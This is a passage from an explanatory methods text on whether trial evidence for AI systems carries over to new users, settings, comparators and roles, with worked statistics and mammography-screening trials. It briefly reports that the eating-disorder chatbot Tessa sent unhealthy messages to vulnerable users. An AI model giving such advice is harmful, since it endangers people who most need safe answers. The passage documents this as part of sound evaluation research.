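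Some trials also exclude people after seeing how they respond to the drug. In a trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease, 632 patients first tried the drug, and only the 215 who improved on it went on to the main comparison. Two trials of the heart drug carvedilol dropped 6% and 9% of eligible patients during an initial period on the drug, mostly because their heart failure worsened or they had other adverse events. Complications were then much rarer in the main phase. Exclusions like these make it especially hard to apply a trial's result to a new population, because an analyst can't tell from the records of people who have never taken the drug which of them would respond badly to it.

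Readers may not learn who was excluded from a trial. Among trials that led to official clinical alerts in the US, the main reports listed 63% of the eligibility criteria on average, and the alerts listed only 19%.

The two warfarin trials in stroke prevention show how hard it is to adjust for differences between populations. Their patients looked similar, but rates of bleeding inside the skull differed 19-fold. All the patients in the trial with little bleeding had an irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and all those in the other had a normal rhythm. Because the trials had no overlap on heart rhythm, the data can't separate its effect from that of unrecorded differences between them. Rothwell advises finding out how patients were referred, investigated and selected, which is often more informative than a table of their characteristics.

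### Narrowing the range

A range from −1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to settle many decisions, so statisticians have looked for defensible ways to narrow it. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) divides the target population into people the trial represents well, people it represents thinly and people it doesn't represent. The overall effect is the average of the three groups' effects, weighted by each group's share of the population, as in the helpline example. The analyst estimates the effect for the well-represented group and tries different values for the other two.

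In *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, Huang (2024) expresses the error from ignoring a missing group as the group's share of the target population times the difference between its effect and everyone else's. If severe users make up half of the helpline's users and lose 1.8 points while the others gain 1.8 on average, the error is 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8, which is as large as the estimate itself.

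Huang applies this to a cash-grant programme for young adults in northern Uganda. Among people who had applied and passed a screening, the grant increased vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting to match the region's population by age, education and similar characteristics reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had been motivated enough to apply, so even if motivation had been measured, there were no unmotivated participants to give more weight to. Huang calculates that the training estimate would fall to zero if 37% of the population had no counterpart in the experiment and belonging to that group explained 37% of the variation in effects. For the effect on earnings, the figure is 18%, and that estimate was already too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

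Some bounds assume nothing about the missing group except the limits of the outcome scale. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, derive such bounds for studies in which some kinds of people always or never receive a treatment. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the width of their bounds equals the share of such people. When a group is missing from a trial, both its outcome with the system and its outcome with the comparator are unknown. Its effect could be anything from −1 to +1, so the width of the bounds is twice the group's share.

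This gives a rule for when worst-case bounds are useful. If a share $p$ of the target population is missing from the trial and the average benefit for everyone else is $d$, the lower bound on the overall benefit is above zero only when $d > p/(1-p)$. With 10% missing, a benefit of just over 11 percentage points is enough. With half missing, as on the helpline, even a perfect result in the other half would not be enough.

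Sometimes only a combination of characteristics is missing. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) analyses an opioid-treatment trial in which overlap fails for Hispanic women with a history of both amphetamine and benzodiazepine use. Evidence on related groups can help here, at the price of an assumption. *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* (2026) considers trials that treat couples, where one type of couple is absent. Write $\tau_{10}$ for the effect when only the first partner has diabetes, $\tau_{01}$ when only the second does, and so on. If each partner's diabetes adds a fixed amount to the effect regardless of the other's, then

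$$\tau_{10} = \tau_{00} + \tau_{11} - \tau_{01}$$

and the three observed types supply the fourth. The same reasoning could fill in severe users with anxiety from a trial that included severe users without it, plus mild users with and without. It couldn't fill in severe users from a trial that had none. The paper also gives bounds for when the amounts don't simply add up.

Two other common responses are to exclude the missing people from the target population, or to leave out of the analysis the characteristic on which they differ. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) found that neither answered the original question accurately in a simulation and an example about testing for sexually transmitted infections. Filling the gap with a simulation model built from outside knowledge gave an accurate answer, provided that the researchers chose the model well. That is hard to do for AI systems,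 because there is often little outside knowledge about how severely ill people respond to a chatbot.

### Effect modifiers that nobody measured

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst knows which characteristics matter and has records of them, but often this isn't true. *Demonstrating transportability of real-world evidence* calls it nearly impossible to capture every relevant difference in data from routine care. It describes an analysis that used survival figures for an aggressive breast cancer from the United States to estimate survival in France, without accounting for some socioeconomic factors. The researchers judged that these factors would matter little. They may have been right, but they couldn't check this with the data they had.

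Analysts can work out how large the resulting error might be. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) subtracts a correction from the transport formula and recalculates the result for a series of plausible corrections. The correction represents whatever difference remains between trial participants and other people with the same recorded characteristics.

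Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, split the error from a hidden characteristic into two parts that are easier to argue about. If the characteristic changes the effect linearly, the error is the strength of its influence multiplied by how unevenly it is distributed between the trial and the target. Suppose people who sought out a chatbot themselves gain 2 points more than people whom a website steered towards it. If 80% of trial participants had sought it out but only 30% of equally ill helpline users have, the transported estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1 point too high. The analyst can also check whether the conclusion would hold if a hidden characteristic were as influential as a recorded one, such as severity. This test is sensible, but it assumes that the recorded characteristics are a fair guide to the unrecorded ones.

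A companion paper, *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026), instead limits how much outcomes can change. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics under the same option, each outcome is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times as common in the target population as in the trial. It then calculates the lowest and highest average effects compatible with the data. In simulations with a hidden effect modifier, the usual 95% confidence interval was 0.80 wide and contained the true effect about 70% of the time. With $\Lambda = 2$, the bounds were 2.76 wide and always contained it. Bounds that assumed only the limits of the outcome scale were 14.6 wide.

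Their simulations are a stronger warning about large trials than the helpline example. As the trial grew from 200 to 5,000 participants, the share of ordinary confidence intervals that contained the true effect fell from about 50% to under 10%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Someone still has to choose $\Lambda$, because trial data can't determine it. The paper suggests reporting the smallest $\Lambda$ at which the conclusion fails, so that readers can judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. This is better than assuming no shift without saying so. But the bounds require overlap, so they can't replace evidence on severe users when the trial included no such users.

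### Base rates

A trial result can also mean something different for new users simply because the outcome is more common among them. Suppose a prevention chatbot lowers the risk of illness from 10% to 5% in its trial, and the new users have a 40% risk without it. If the chatbot halves the risk for everyone, it prevents 20 cases per 100 new users. If it lowers the risk by 5 percentage points for everyone, it prevents 5. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) proves that the ratio and the difference can't both be the same in two populations unless the treatment has no effect or the populations would have the same average outcomes anyway. Epidemiologists tend to favour the ratio, but the paper finds no logical reason to prefer it in general. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of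 Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both kinds of measure, since an effect can look constant on one scale and vary on another.

Base rates affect detection even more. For example, a crisis detector might have 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of people in crisis) and 95% *specificity* (it doesn't flag 95% of people who aren't in crisis). The table shows how it would perform for 1,000 users in two roles.

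| Per 1,000 users | 1% in crisis | 40% in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 10 | 400 |
| People in crisis whom it flags | 9 | 360 |
| People in crisis whom it misses | 1 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 50 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 92% |
| Chance that an unflagged user is in crisis | 0.1% | 6.6% |

The detector is identical in both columns. Staff in the second role would find its alarms far more trustworthy and might well conclude that it works better there, even though it misses 40 times as many people. A record of one missed crisis per 1,000 users therefore depends on the first role as much as on the detector.

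This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they may change. Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of crisis. Suppose the detector catches 95% of crises that people describe openly and 45% of those they only hint at. If people describe nine in ten crises openly in the source role, overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If they describe only half openly in the target role, sensitivity falls to 70%, and the detector misses 120 people per 1,000 instead of 40. If severely ill people describe their crises more openly, sensitivity rises instead. It reaches 95% when every crisis is described openly, and the detector then misses 20 people per 1,000.

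Differences this large do occur. The questionnaire that screened some of Tessa's early users is much better at detecting anorexia than purging disorder, so its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of disorders. Specificity can shift too, because people with a long illness may talk about self-harm or not eating when they are in no immediate danger. If specificity dropped from 95% to 85% in the second role, false alarms would triple from 30 to 90 per 1,000 users. A developer who recorded the type of each crisis in the source role can recalculate sensitivity for a new mix, but only for types that occurred in that role.

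## When the setting, the comparator or the outcome changes

Reweighting a trial's participants corrects for differences in who the users are, but not for differences in where they use the system, what it replaces, or what result they need from it. The political scientists Egami and Hartman cover all of these by dividing external validity into four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The comparator belongs under treatments, because an effect is the difference in outcomes between two treatments and can change when either treatment does. The task, the system's version and the human oversight belong there too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from one model version, a narrow task and users who know AI well may not hold for other models, tasks or users.

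A setting is a place and time, including its institutions. A system that takes on a new role often enters a new setting too. The new setting alone can change the system's effect, even though setting isn't one of the six parts of a deployment role.

### Local conditions behind a result

A trial can show how much a feature of the setting matters only if that feature varied within the trial. Rothwell describes two trials of surgery to prevent strokes by clearing a narrowed neck artery. The important feature varied in one trial but hardly at all in the other.

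The trial with little variation accepted only surgeons with excellent records, and its organisers barred those whose patients did badly once it was under way. In later case series, operative mortality was far higher than in the trial, and the risk of stroke or death was about three times as high. Nobody could have predicted this from the trial's data, because no surgeons with weaker records took part.

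The other trial, the European Carotid Surgery Trial, enrolled patients who had recently had symptoms. The median delay between a patient's last symptoms and entry into the trial was more than two months in the United Kingdom and three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Surgery can prevent a stroke only during a short period after the symptoms, so its benefit differed greatly between these health systems. Because both fast and slow centres took part, the researchers could report their results separately, and a hospital can look up the figure for centres like itself instead of relying on the overall average, which would be misleading for both kinds of hospital.

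The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie call conditions like these *support factors*, meaning the other conditions an intervention needs to produce its effect. Skilled surgeons and fast referral are support factors for this operation. A trial with a good result must have had enough of the support factors, but the result doesn't show what they were, because the treatment and control groups usually have them equally. Finding them requires working out how the intervention produces its effect and what each step needs.

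In a trial of the waiting-list chatbot ED ESSI, for example, users were more likely than the comparison group to start treatment, but clinics had already offered everyone in the trial an appointment. A helpline using the same chatbot would serve people with no appointment, and encouraging them to start treatment can't have the same effect where no clinic has a place for them.

*From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2019) tested how well the effect of family size on mothers' work in some countries and years predicts the effect in others. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the children's sex is close to random, so every census contains a natural experiment on this effect. The paper used over 100 of these experiments from around the world, going back to 1960. Information about the setting (the country and year) reduced the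 prediction errors more than information about the individual mothers did.

This is partly because censuses record little about individuals, and because some of the country-level variables, such as the share of people in work, were closely related to the outcomes. Even so, if chatbots resemble this case, adjusting for age and severity of illness could leave much of the error. Dehejia and colleagues also cite the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that development programmes tended to do worse when governments ran them than when non-governmental organisations did.

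### Predicting an effect from a few sites

With results from several sites, an analyst can try to estimate how each feature of the setting changes the effect. The difficulty is that there are usually more features than sites. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, work out what the data can still establish. Their simplest example has two features, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and assumes that each adds to the effect in a straight line:

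$$\tau(c_1, c_2) = \tau_0 + c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect at a site, $\tau_0$ is the effect where both features are zero, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the amounts that one unit of each feature adds.

Suppose two universities test a support chatbot. Let $c_1$ be the number of counsellors per 1,000 students and $c_2$ the number of hours a week timetabled for using the chatbot. The first university, site (0,0), has neither, and its students gain 0.5 points on a wellbeing scale. The second, site (1,1), has one of each, and its students gain 1.7 points. The two features together therefore add 1.2 points, but we can't tell how much each contributes, because the universities differ in both.

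For a third university with two counsellors and two compulsory hours, site (2,2), this doesn't matter. Doubling both features doubles their joint contribution, so the predicted gain is 0.5 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.9 points. For a university with one counsellor and no compulsory hours, site (1,0), the gain is $0.5 + \theta_1$, and $\theta_1$ could be anything. For example, the counsellor might add 5 points and the compulsory hour take away 3.8, which still gives a joint contribution of 1.2.

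The analyst can narrow this by capping each feature's contribution. If neither feature can change the effect by more than 1 point in either direction, $\theta_1$ is at most 1. It is at least 0.2, because the set hour can contribute at most 1 of the 1.2 points. The gain at site (1,0) is then between 0.7 and 1.5 points. A cap of 0.5 would contradict the data, because two contributions of at most 0.5 can't add up to 1.2.

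The prediction for site (2,2) is exact only because it assumes a straight line. That site is further from anything the universities tested than site (1,0), which shares a feature with each of them. If a second counsellor adds less than the first, 2.9 is too high, and nothing in the framework would reveal this. The range for site (1,0) may well deserve more trust. Enrolling more students at the two original universities would not narrow it, but a small trial at a university with a counsellor and no set hours would measure the missing quantity directly.

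Boyarsky and colleagues tried the method on seven experiments with small loans, each in a different country. They predicted the effect on household revenue in one country from the other six, then compared the prediction with the real result. Their model had nine terms describing the lending environment, built from the interest rate, the loan size and the way lenders promoted the loans. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the terms remained unknown.

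When the researchers capped each term and assumed that access to credit doesn't become more valuable as credit gets more expensive, they couldn't determine whether loans would raise or lower revenue in Bosnia or Morocco. They then added a much stronger assumption, that no interaction or squared term matters more than any single feature does by itself. This narrowed the range for Bosnia to between 37 and 127 units of revenue, and the real estimate was 80. The range for Morocco still ran from −1,653 to 4,763, although the real estimate was almost the same, at 81. Morocco's lending environment differed from the other countries' mainly in ways about which those countries' data provided no information.

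The Bosnian result is also fragile. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between −1,070 and 1,407. The researchers split the data in seven ways for estimation, and in four of them no solution satisfied all the assumptions. Under a milder version of the strong assumption, the effect could be positive or negative.

The framework also assumes that a feature of the setting shifts the effect by the same amount for everyone. In Dehejia and colleagues' data, however, the influence of mothers' own characteristics tended to depend on the country. Similarly, an on-site counsellor probably matters more to a severely ill student than to a mildly unhappy one. When a new role changes both the users and the setting, the true effect could therefore lie outside the calculated range.

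### Replacing a waiting list with a human

A change of comparator sometimes needs only a subtraction. Suppose a chatbot beats a waiting list by 0.20 standard deviations, about what Tessa achieved on concern about weight and shape, and that support from a trained human beats a waiting list by an assumed 0.60. Write $Y^C$, $Y^H$ and $Y^W$ for the outcomes that a person would have with the chatbot, the human and the waiting list, with higher values being better. Then

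$$E(Y^C - Y^H) = E(Y^C - Y^W) - E(Y^H - Y^W) = 0.20 - 0.60 = -0.40$$

The chatbot and the humans it would replace were both compared with a waiting list, so the waiting list cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other. The chatbot is 0.40 standard deviations worse than the humans, even though a trial found that it works better than a waiting list.

Statisticians call this an *indirect comparison*. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, use dietary advice as an example. Trials comparing dietitians with doctors, and dietitians with nurses, make it possible to compare doctors with nurses. They warn against directly comparing the scores of groups from different trials, such as the chatbot users in one and the people with human support in the other. Doing so loses the benefit of randomisation,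 so a difference between the two groups of people can be mistaken for a difference between the treatments.

The uncertainty in the two estimates adds up. As *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* sets out, the variance of an indirect estimate is the sum of the variances of the two direct ones:

$$V_{CH} = V_{CW} + V_{HW}$$

If the standard errors are 0.08 for the chatbot and 0.10 for the human, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.10^2}$, or about 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.65 to −0.15. According to *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*, an indirect comparison needs four times as many trials as a direct one to reach the same precision, if the trials are equally precise and evenly divided between the two sides. The variances of the two sides add, so each side needs twice as many trials as the direct comparison.

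A fair argument for a chatbot is that human services don't reach everyone. If a human service answers only a share $q$ of the people who contact it and the rest get nothing, its average benefit is $0.60q$, so a chatbot that answers everyone does better once $q$ falls below one third. NEDA's helpline gave no immediate response to 46% of first-time contacts. Even if none of them had ever got through, the humans would have averaged 0.60 × 0.54 = 0.32 on these assumed figures, still more than the chatbot's 0.20. The chatbot would do better if the human advantage were small enough or the backlog bad enough.

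### When the subtraction is invalid

The calculation requires the two sets of trials to be alike in everything that changes the size of either effect. Chaimani and colleagues call this condition *transitivity*. The waiting list has to be the same in both sets. If people on one waiting list got a weekly phone call and people on the other got nothing, the effects of the two waiting lists don't cancel out.

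The trials also have to enroll similar people. Suppose the chatbot trial enrolled mildly distressed people and the human-support trial enrolled severely ill ones, and that human support has an effect of 0.60 in severely ill people but only 0.30 in mildly distressed people. The chatbot is then 0.10 worse than human support for mildly distressed people. How it compares for severely ill people is unknown, because nobody has measured its effect on them. The 0.40 difference between the trials is therefore not a valid estimate for either group.

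Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons*, explain that differences between the trials cause bias only when they involve effect modifiers, which are characteristics that change how well one treatment works relative to another. Characteristics that affect how well people do under any treatment are harmless, since each trial compares like with like. Analysts can try to adjust for effect modifiers, usually with full records from their own company's trial and only published summaries of a competitor's. In simulations, two regression-based methods removed the bias when their assumptions held. A method that reweights participants did poorly in nearly every scenario and sometimes increased the bias. All of the methods failed when an effect modifier was missing from the data.

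Standardised scores can make two treatments with identical benefits appear to differ. A gain of 2 points is 0.4 standard deviations in a trial where scores have a standard deviation of 5, but 0.5 in a trial of more similar people, where the standard deviation is 4. If both trials used the same questionnaire, it is safer to subtract one effect from the other in the original units.

The subtraction fails more fundamentally for a crisis helpline, because transitivity also requires that researchers could, at least in principle, randomise the same people to all three options. No ethical trial would put a suicidal caller on a waiting list for months, so there is no indirect comparison between the chatbot and the human for those callers. Estimates of this kind come from people who could safely wait. For example, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and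 colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of chatbots for depression and anxiety and excluded people at risk of suicide.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of comparator affects how large a treatment's benefit appears. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a review of psychological treatments for depression in which effects were largest in trials that used a waiting list or usual care as the control and smallest in trials that used an active control. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found a similar pattern among university students. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44 against waiting lists and other weak controls. In two trials against another chatbot, the estimates slightly favoured the control, but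 the intervals were wide enough that a large difference in either direction is possible.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports that chatbots reduced depression by 0.60 standard deviations in 15 studies with active controls and by 0.49 in 12 with passive ones, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = .46). So a chatbot's advantage may not always shrink against an active control. But the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, and an active control isn't necessarily a trained human.

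The best remedy is a single trial that directly compares the chatbot, a waiting list and the human-led alternative in the same population and on the same scale. Shao and colleagues list one that randomised 995 distressed students in Israel to a generative chatbot, a waiting list or face-to-face group therapy.

### Surrogate outcomes

A *surrogate outcome* is measured in place of the outcome people care about, often because that outcome is rare or slow to appear. For example, concern about weight and shape is a surrogate for developing an eating disorder. A surrogate that predicts the outcome in one role may not predict it after the role changes. In a famous medical case, doctors trusted a surrogate and patients died.

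People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, which raised hopes that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, and *Preliminary report* (1989) gives its first results. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The surrogate outcome, the frequency of extra beats, had therefore already improved in everyone in the main comparison.

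Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Non-fatal heart problems were about equally common in both groups, so a safety monitor that counted only those would have missed the danger.

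The extra heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to infer that a drug that removes the predictor also removes the risk. A treatment's effect on the real outcome is its effect through the surrogate plus its effect by every other route, and measuring the surrogate captures only the first. These drugs evidently did more harm by other routes than they did good by suppressing the extra heartbeats, though the trial didn't establish how. Rothwell writes that many treatments have improved a surrogate that had predicted the real outcome in earlier studies, then proved useless or harmful in large trials.

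Attitude scales have better support than this in prevention. The Tessa trial measured new eating disorders as well as attitudes, and both moved in the right direction. In a crisis, though, the outcome is whether the person is safe that night, and a measure of weight concern can't stand in for it. The trial measured changes over three and six months, while a crisis may last hours. A person in danger can also score well. The user who told Tessa that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight might have had a good score on a body-image scale at that time.

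Rare harm barely changes an average on an attitude scale. Suppose a chatbot lowers concern by 0.20 standard deviations in 199 users out of 200, but gives the last user bad advice that raises her concern by 2 standard deviations. The average improvement is then 0.19 instead of 0.20. No trial of ordinary size could detect that difference, and on a helpline the harmed user may be the person who most needed a safe answer.

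A team preparing a chatbot for crisis work would have to measure other things, such as how often it recognises an emergency, how often it gives dangerous advice, and whether users are alive and in care a week later. Only the last is close to the real outcome. Whether the chatbot gives someone an emergency number is a surrogate measure, because the person may not call. User ratings are an even weaker measure, as the trial of motivational interviewing showed.

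Designing a new scale for the new role is also risky. Rothwell cites a review of 2,000 schizophrenia trials that used 640 different scales. Researchers had devised many of these scales for a single trial, with no evidence that they were reliable, and they were more likely than established scales to show a significant effect. Results also depend on who measures them. The recorded risk of stroke after neck-artery surgery depends heavily on whether a surgeon or a neurologist examined the patients. The company that ran Tessa judged which of the chatbot's messages from its last weekend were unhealthy.

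## When the human part changes: from adviser to sole decision maker to agent

An AI system's role can change even when its users, setting and desired outcome stay the same, because people do less of the work around it. A tool that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist is an adviser. If the hospital stops asking radiologists to look at the scans, the same tool becomes the sole decision maker. A language model that can send messages, move money or change records without a person carrying out each step is an agent. Evidence gathered before such a change includes the effect of human checking that no longer happens.

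### Triage, add-on and replacement

Researchers who study diagnostic tests have names for the roles a test can play. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) argue that knowing a new test's place among the existing ones helps in choosing how to study it, and they describe three roles. A *triage* test comes first, and only people with a particular result go on to the existing test. For example, doctors use a short set of rules to examine an injured ankle, and patients who test negative don't need an X-ray. An *add-on* test comes after the existing ones, often for only some patients, as when doctors use an expensive scan to look for cancer spread that ordinary scans haven't found. A *replacement* test takes over from the existing one. *Targeted test evaluation* adds a fourth role for a test that creates a pathway where none existed, such as screening for a disease that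 nobody currently screens for.

A triage test can be less accurate than the test that follows it, as long as it rarely misses someone who is ill. A replacement test has no later test to correct its errors, so researchers use different study designs for different roles. For a replacement, Bossuyt and colleagues recommend giving both tests to the same patients or randomising patients between them. For an add-on meant to find more disease, it can be enough to study patients who tested negative on the existing tests and confirm the diagnosis only in those who test positive on the new one.

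The add-on design is cheap to run, but its results can't be reused for a replacement. Suppose a study includes 100 people who are ill. A radiologist finds 80 of them, and an AI then reads only the scans the radiologist cleared and finds 17 of the remaining 20. Nobody knows how many of the other 80 the AI would have found, so its sensitivity when working alone could be anywhere from 17% to 97%.

### Two readers under different rules

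The result depends on how a clinic combines the human and the AI, even when researchers know exactly how accurate each one is. Suppose 10,000 people are screened and 100 of them are ill. The human reader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the AI has 0.85 and 0.90, and their errors are independent.

| Who decides | Ill people missed | False alarms | Share of recalled people who are ill |
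|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| AI alone | 15 | 990 | 8% |
| Recall if either flags | 3 | about 1,436 | 6% |
| Recall only if both flag | 32 | about 50 | 58% |

If either reader can trigger a recall, the clinic misses an ill person only when both readers do, with a probability of 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. A healthy person avoids a false alarm only if both readers clear the scan, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so 14.5% of the 9,900 healthy people get a false alarm. If both readers have to agree on a recall, the clinic finds 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the ill people and gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the healthy people a false alarm.

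These rules correspond to the roles of a diagnostic test. An AI that rereads the scans a human has cleared is an add-on, and either reader can trigger a recall. An AI that reads every scan first and passes on only those it flags is doing triage, so a recall requires both to flag the scan. The human then reads 1,075 scans instead of 10,000.

Suppose the clinic has used the AI as an add-on and missed 3 illnesses per 10,000 people, and that the AI's accuracy stays the same in every role. If the clinic removes the human reader, the number of missed illnesses rises to 15. If it keeps the human but moves the AI to triage, the number rises to 32, even though a human still makes the final decision on every recall.

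Readers' errors are rarely independent, since a tumour hidden by dense tissue is hard for anyone to see, and a human who looks at the AI's answer first may copy its mistakes. If both readers miss $m$ ill people, the either-reader rule misses $m$ and the both-readers rule misses $20 + 15 - m$. With independent errors, $m = 3$. A modest correlation of 0.3 between the readers' errors raises $m$ to about 7, so the either-reader rule misses more than twice as many people as it would if the errors were independent. The same correlation among healthy people raises the false alarms under the both-readers rule from about 50 to about 244.

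If the readers' errors overlap as much as these accuracies allow, $m$ is 15 and the readers share 495 false alarms. The either-reader rule then gives the same results as the AI alone, and the both-readers rule gives the same results as the human alone, so the second reader contributes nothing. The actual overlap can't be worked out from the readers' separate accuracy figures. Measuring it requires both to read the same scans without seeing each other's answers.

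Many screening programmes avoid both simple rules by asking another human to settle disagreements. In the example, that would mean 1,415 extra readings. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies of over a million mammograms, most of them simulations on past data. They warn that replacing one of two radiologists with AI may simply shift the work to settling disagreements. One German simulation left out this step and counted a mammogram as positive if either the AI or a single radiologist flagged it. Cancer detection matched that of two radiologists, but recalls rose from 13.4% to 25.5% of women. The 25.5% is an upper limit, because a human discussion would have removed some of the false alarms.

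### What the Swedish mammography trial supports

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

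Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the other group's 1.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so this difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it met that standard.

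Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening, rather than from a drop in interval cancers. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while interval cancers numbered 82 and 93. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused illness, and two years of follow-up can't tell us which are which.

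This trial supports a narrow role for one particular AI system, which decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram and marks suspicious areas for them, in place of double reading without AI. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all four sites were in Sweden and used one type of mammography machine. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. The trial also doesn't show what the system would add in a country where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because it compared the system with double reading.

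The trial also used version 1.7 of the system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Because a top score brings in a second radiologist, an update that changes the scores can change how much human checking each woman gets.

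### Evidence on AI as the only first reader

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing an AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, which let the researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women. Sossavi and colleagues report that two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.93% of women. One radiologist with the AI found 4.70 and recalled 2.80%, while the AI alone found 4.43 and recalled only 1.55%.

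This is good evidence that the AI could take over the first reading, but nobody in the study depended on the AI's judgement alone. Radiologists still held their usual meetings about mammograms on which the readers disagreed, and women whom only a radiologist had flagged could still be recalled. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, combined the results of the two Swedish studies with those of a Korean one but advised against using the combined figure, because the three studies addressed different questions.

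The clearest demonstration that the role matters is an Aberdeen study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), which assessed 17 ways of using one AI tool on the same 10,889 women. The table compares three of them with routine reading by two radiologists.

| What the AI does | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reading |
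|---|---|---|---|
| Flags further cases after two radiologists have read them | 10.4% more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Replaces the second radiologist when it agrees with the first that no recall is needed | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% less |
| Does both | 10.4% more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% less |

Only the use in the top row took place in practice. The researchers simulated replacing the second radiologist with the AI, so they had to assume that the first radiologist would read just as carefully with only an AI as backup. The change of role could alter how carefully the first radiologist reads.

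When the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that routine reading had not recalled, human reviewers dismissed 96% of them, most often because comparison with earlier mammograms showed nothing new. The 55 women they recalled included 11 with cancer. At the threshold used for this, the AI flagged 14.6% of all the women, while routine reading recalled 4.5%, so as the sole decision maker it would have recalled more than three times as many. A stricter threshold would reduce recalls, but the 11 extra cancers would then no longer be good evidence of what the AI can find. The AI also excluded about one mammogram in ten as outside its intended use, and those women would still need a human reader.

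### When members of the public are part of the system

Evidence can also fail to carry over in the opposite direction, when a system that did well alone is then used by people. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. When given the same descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

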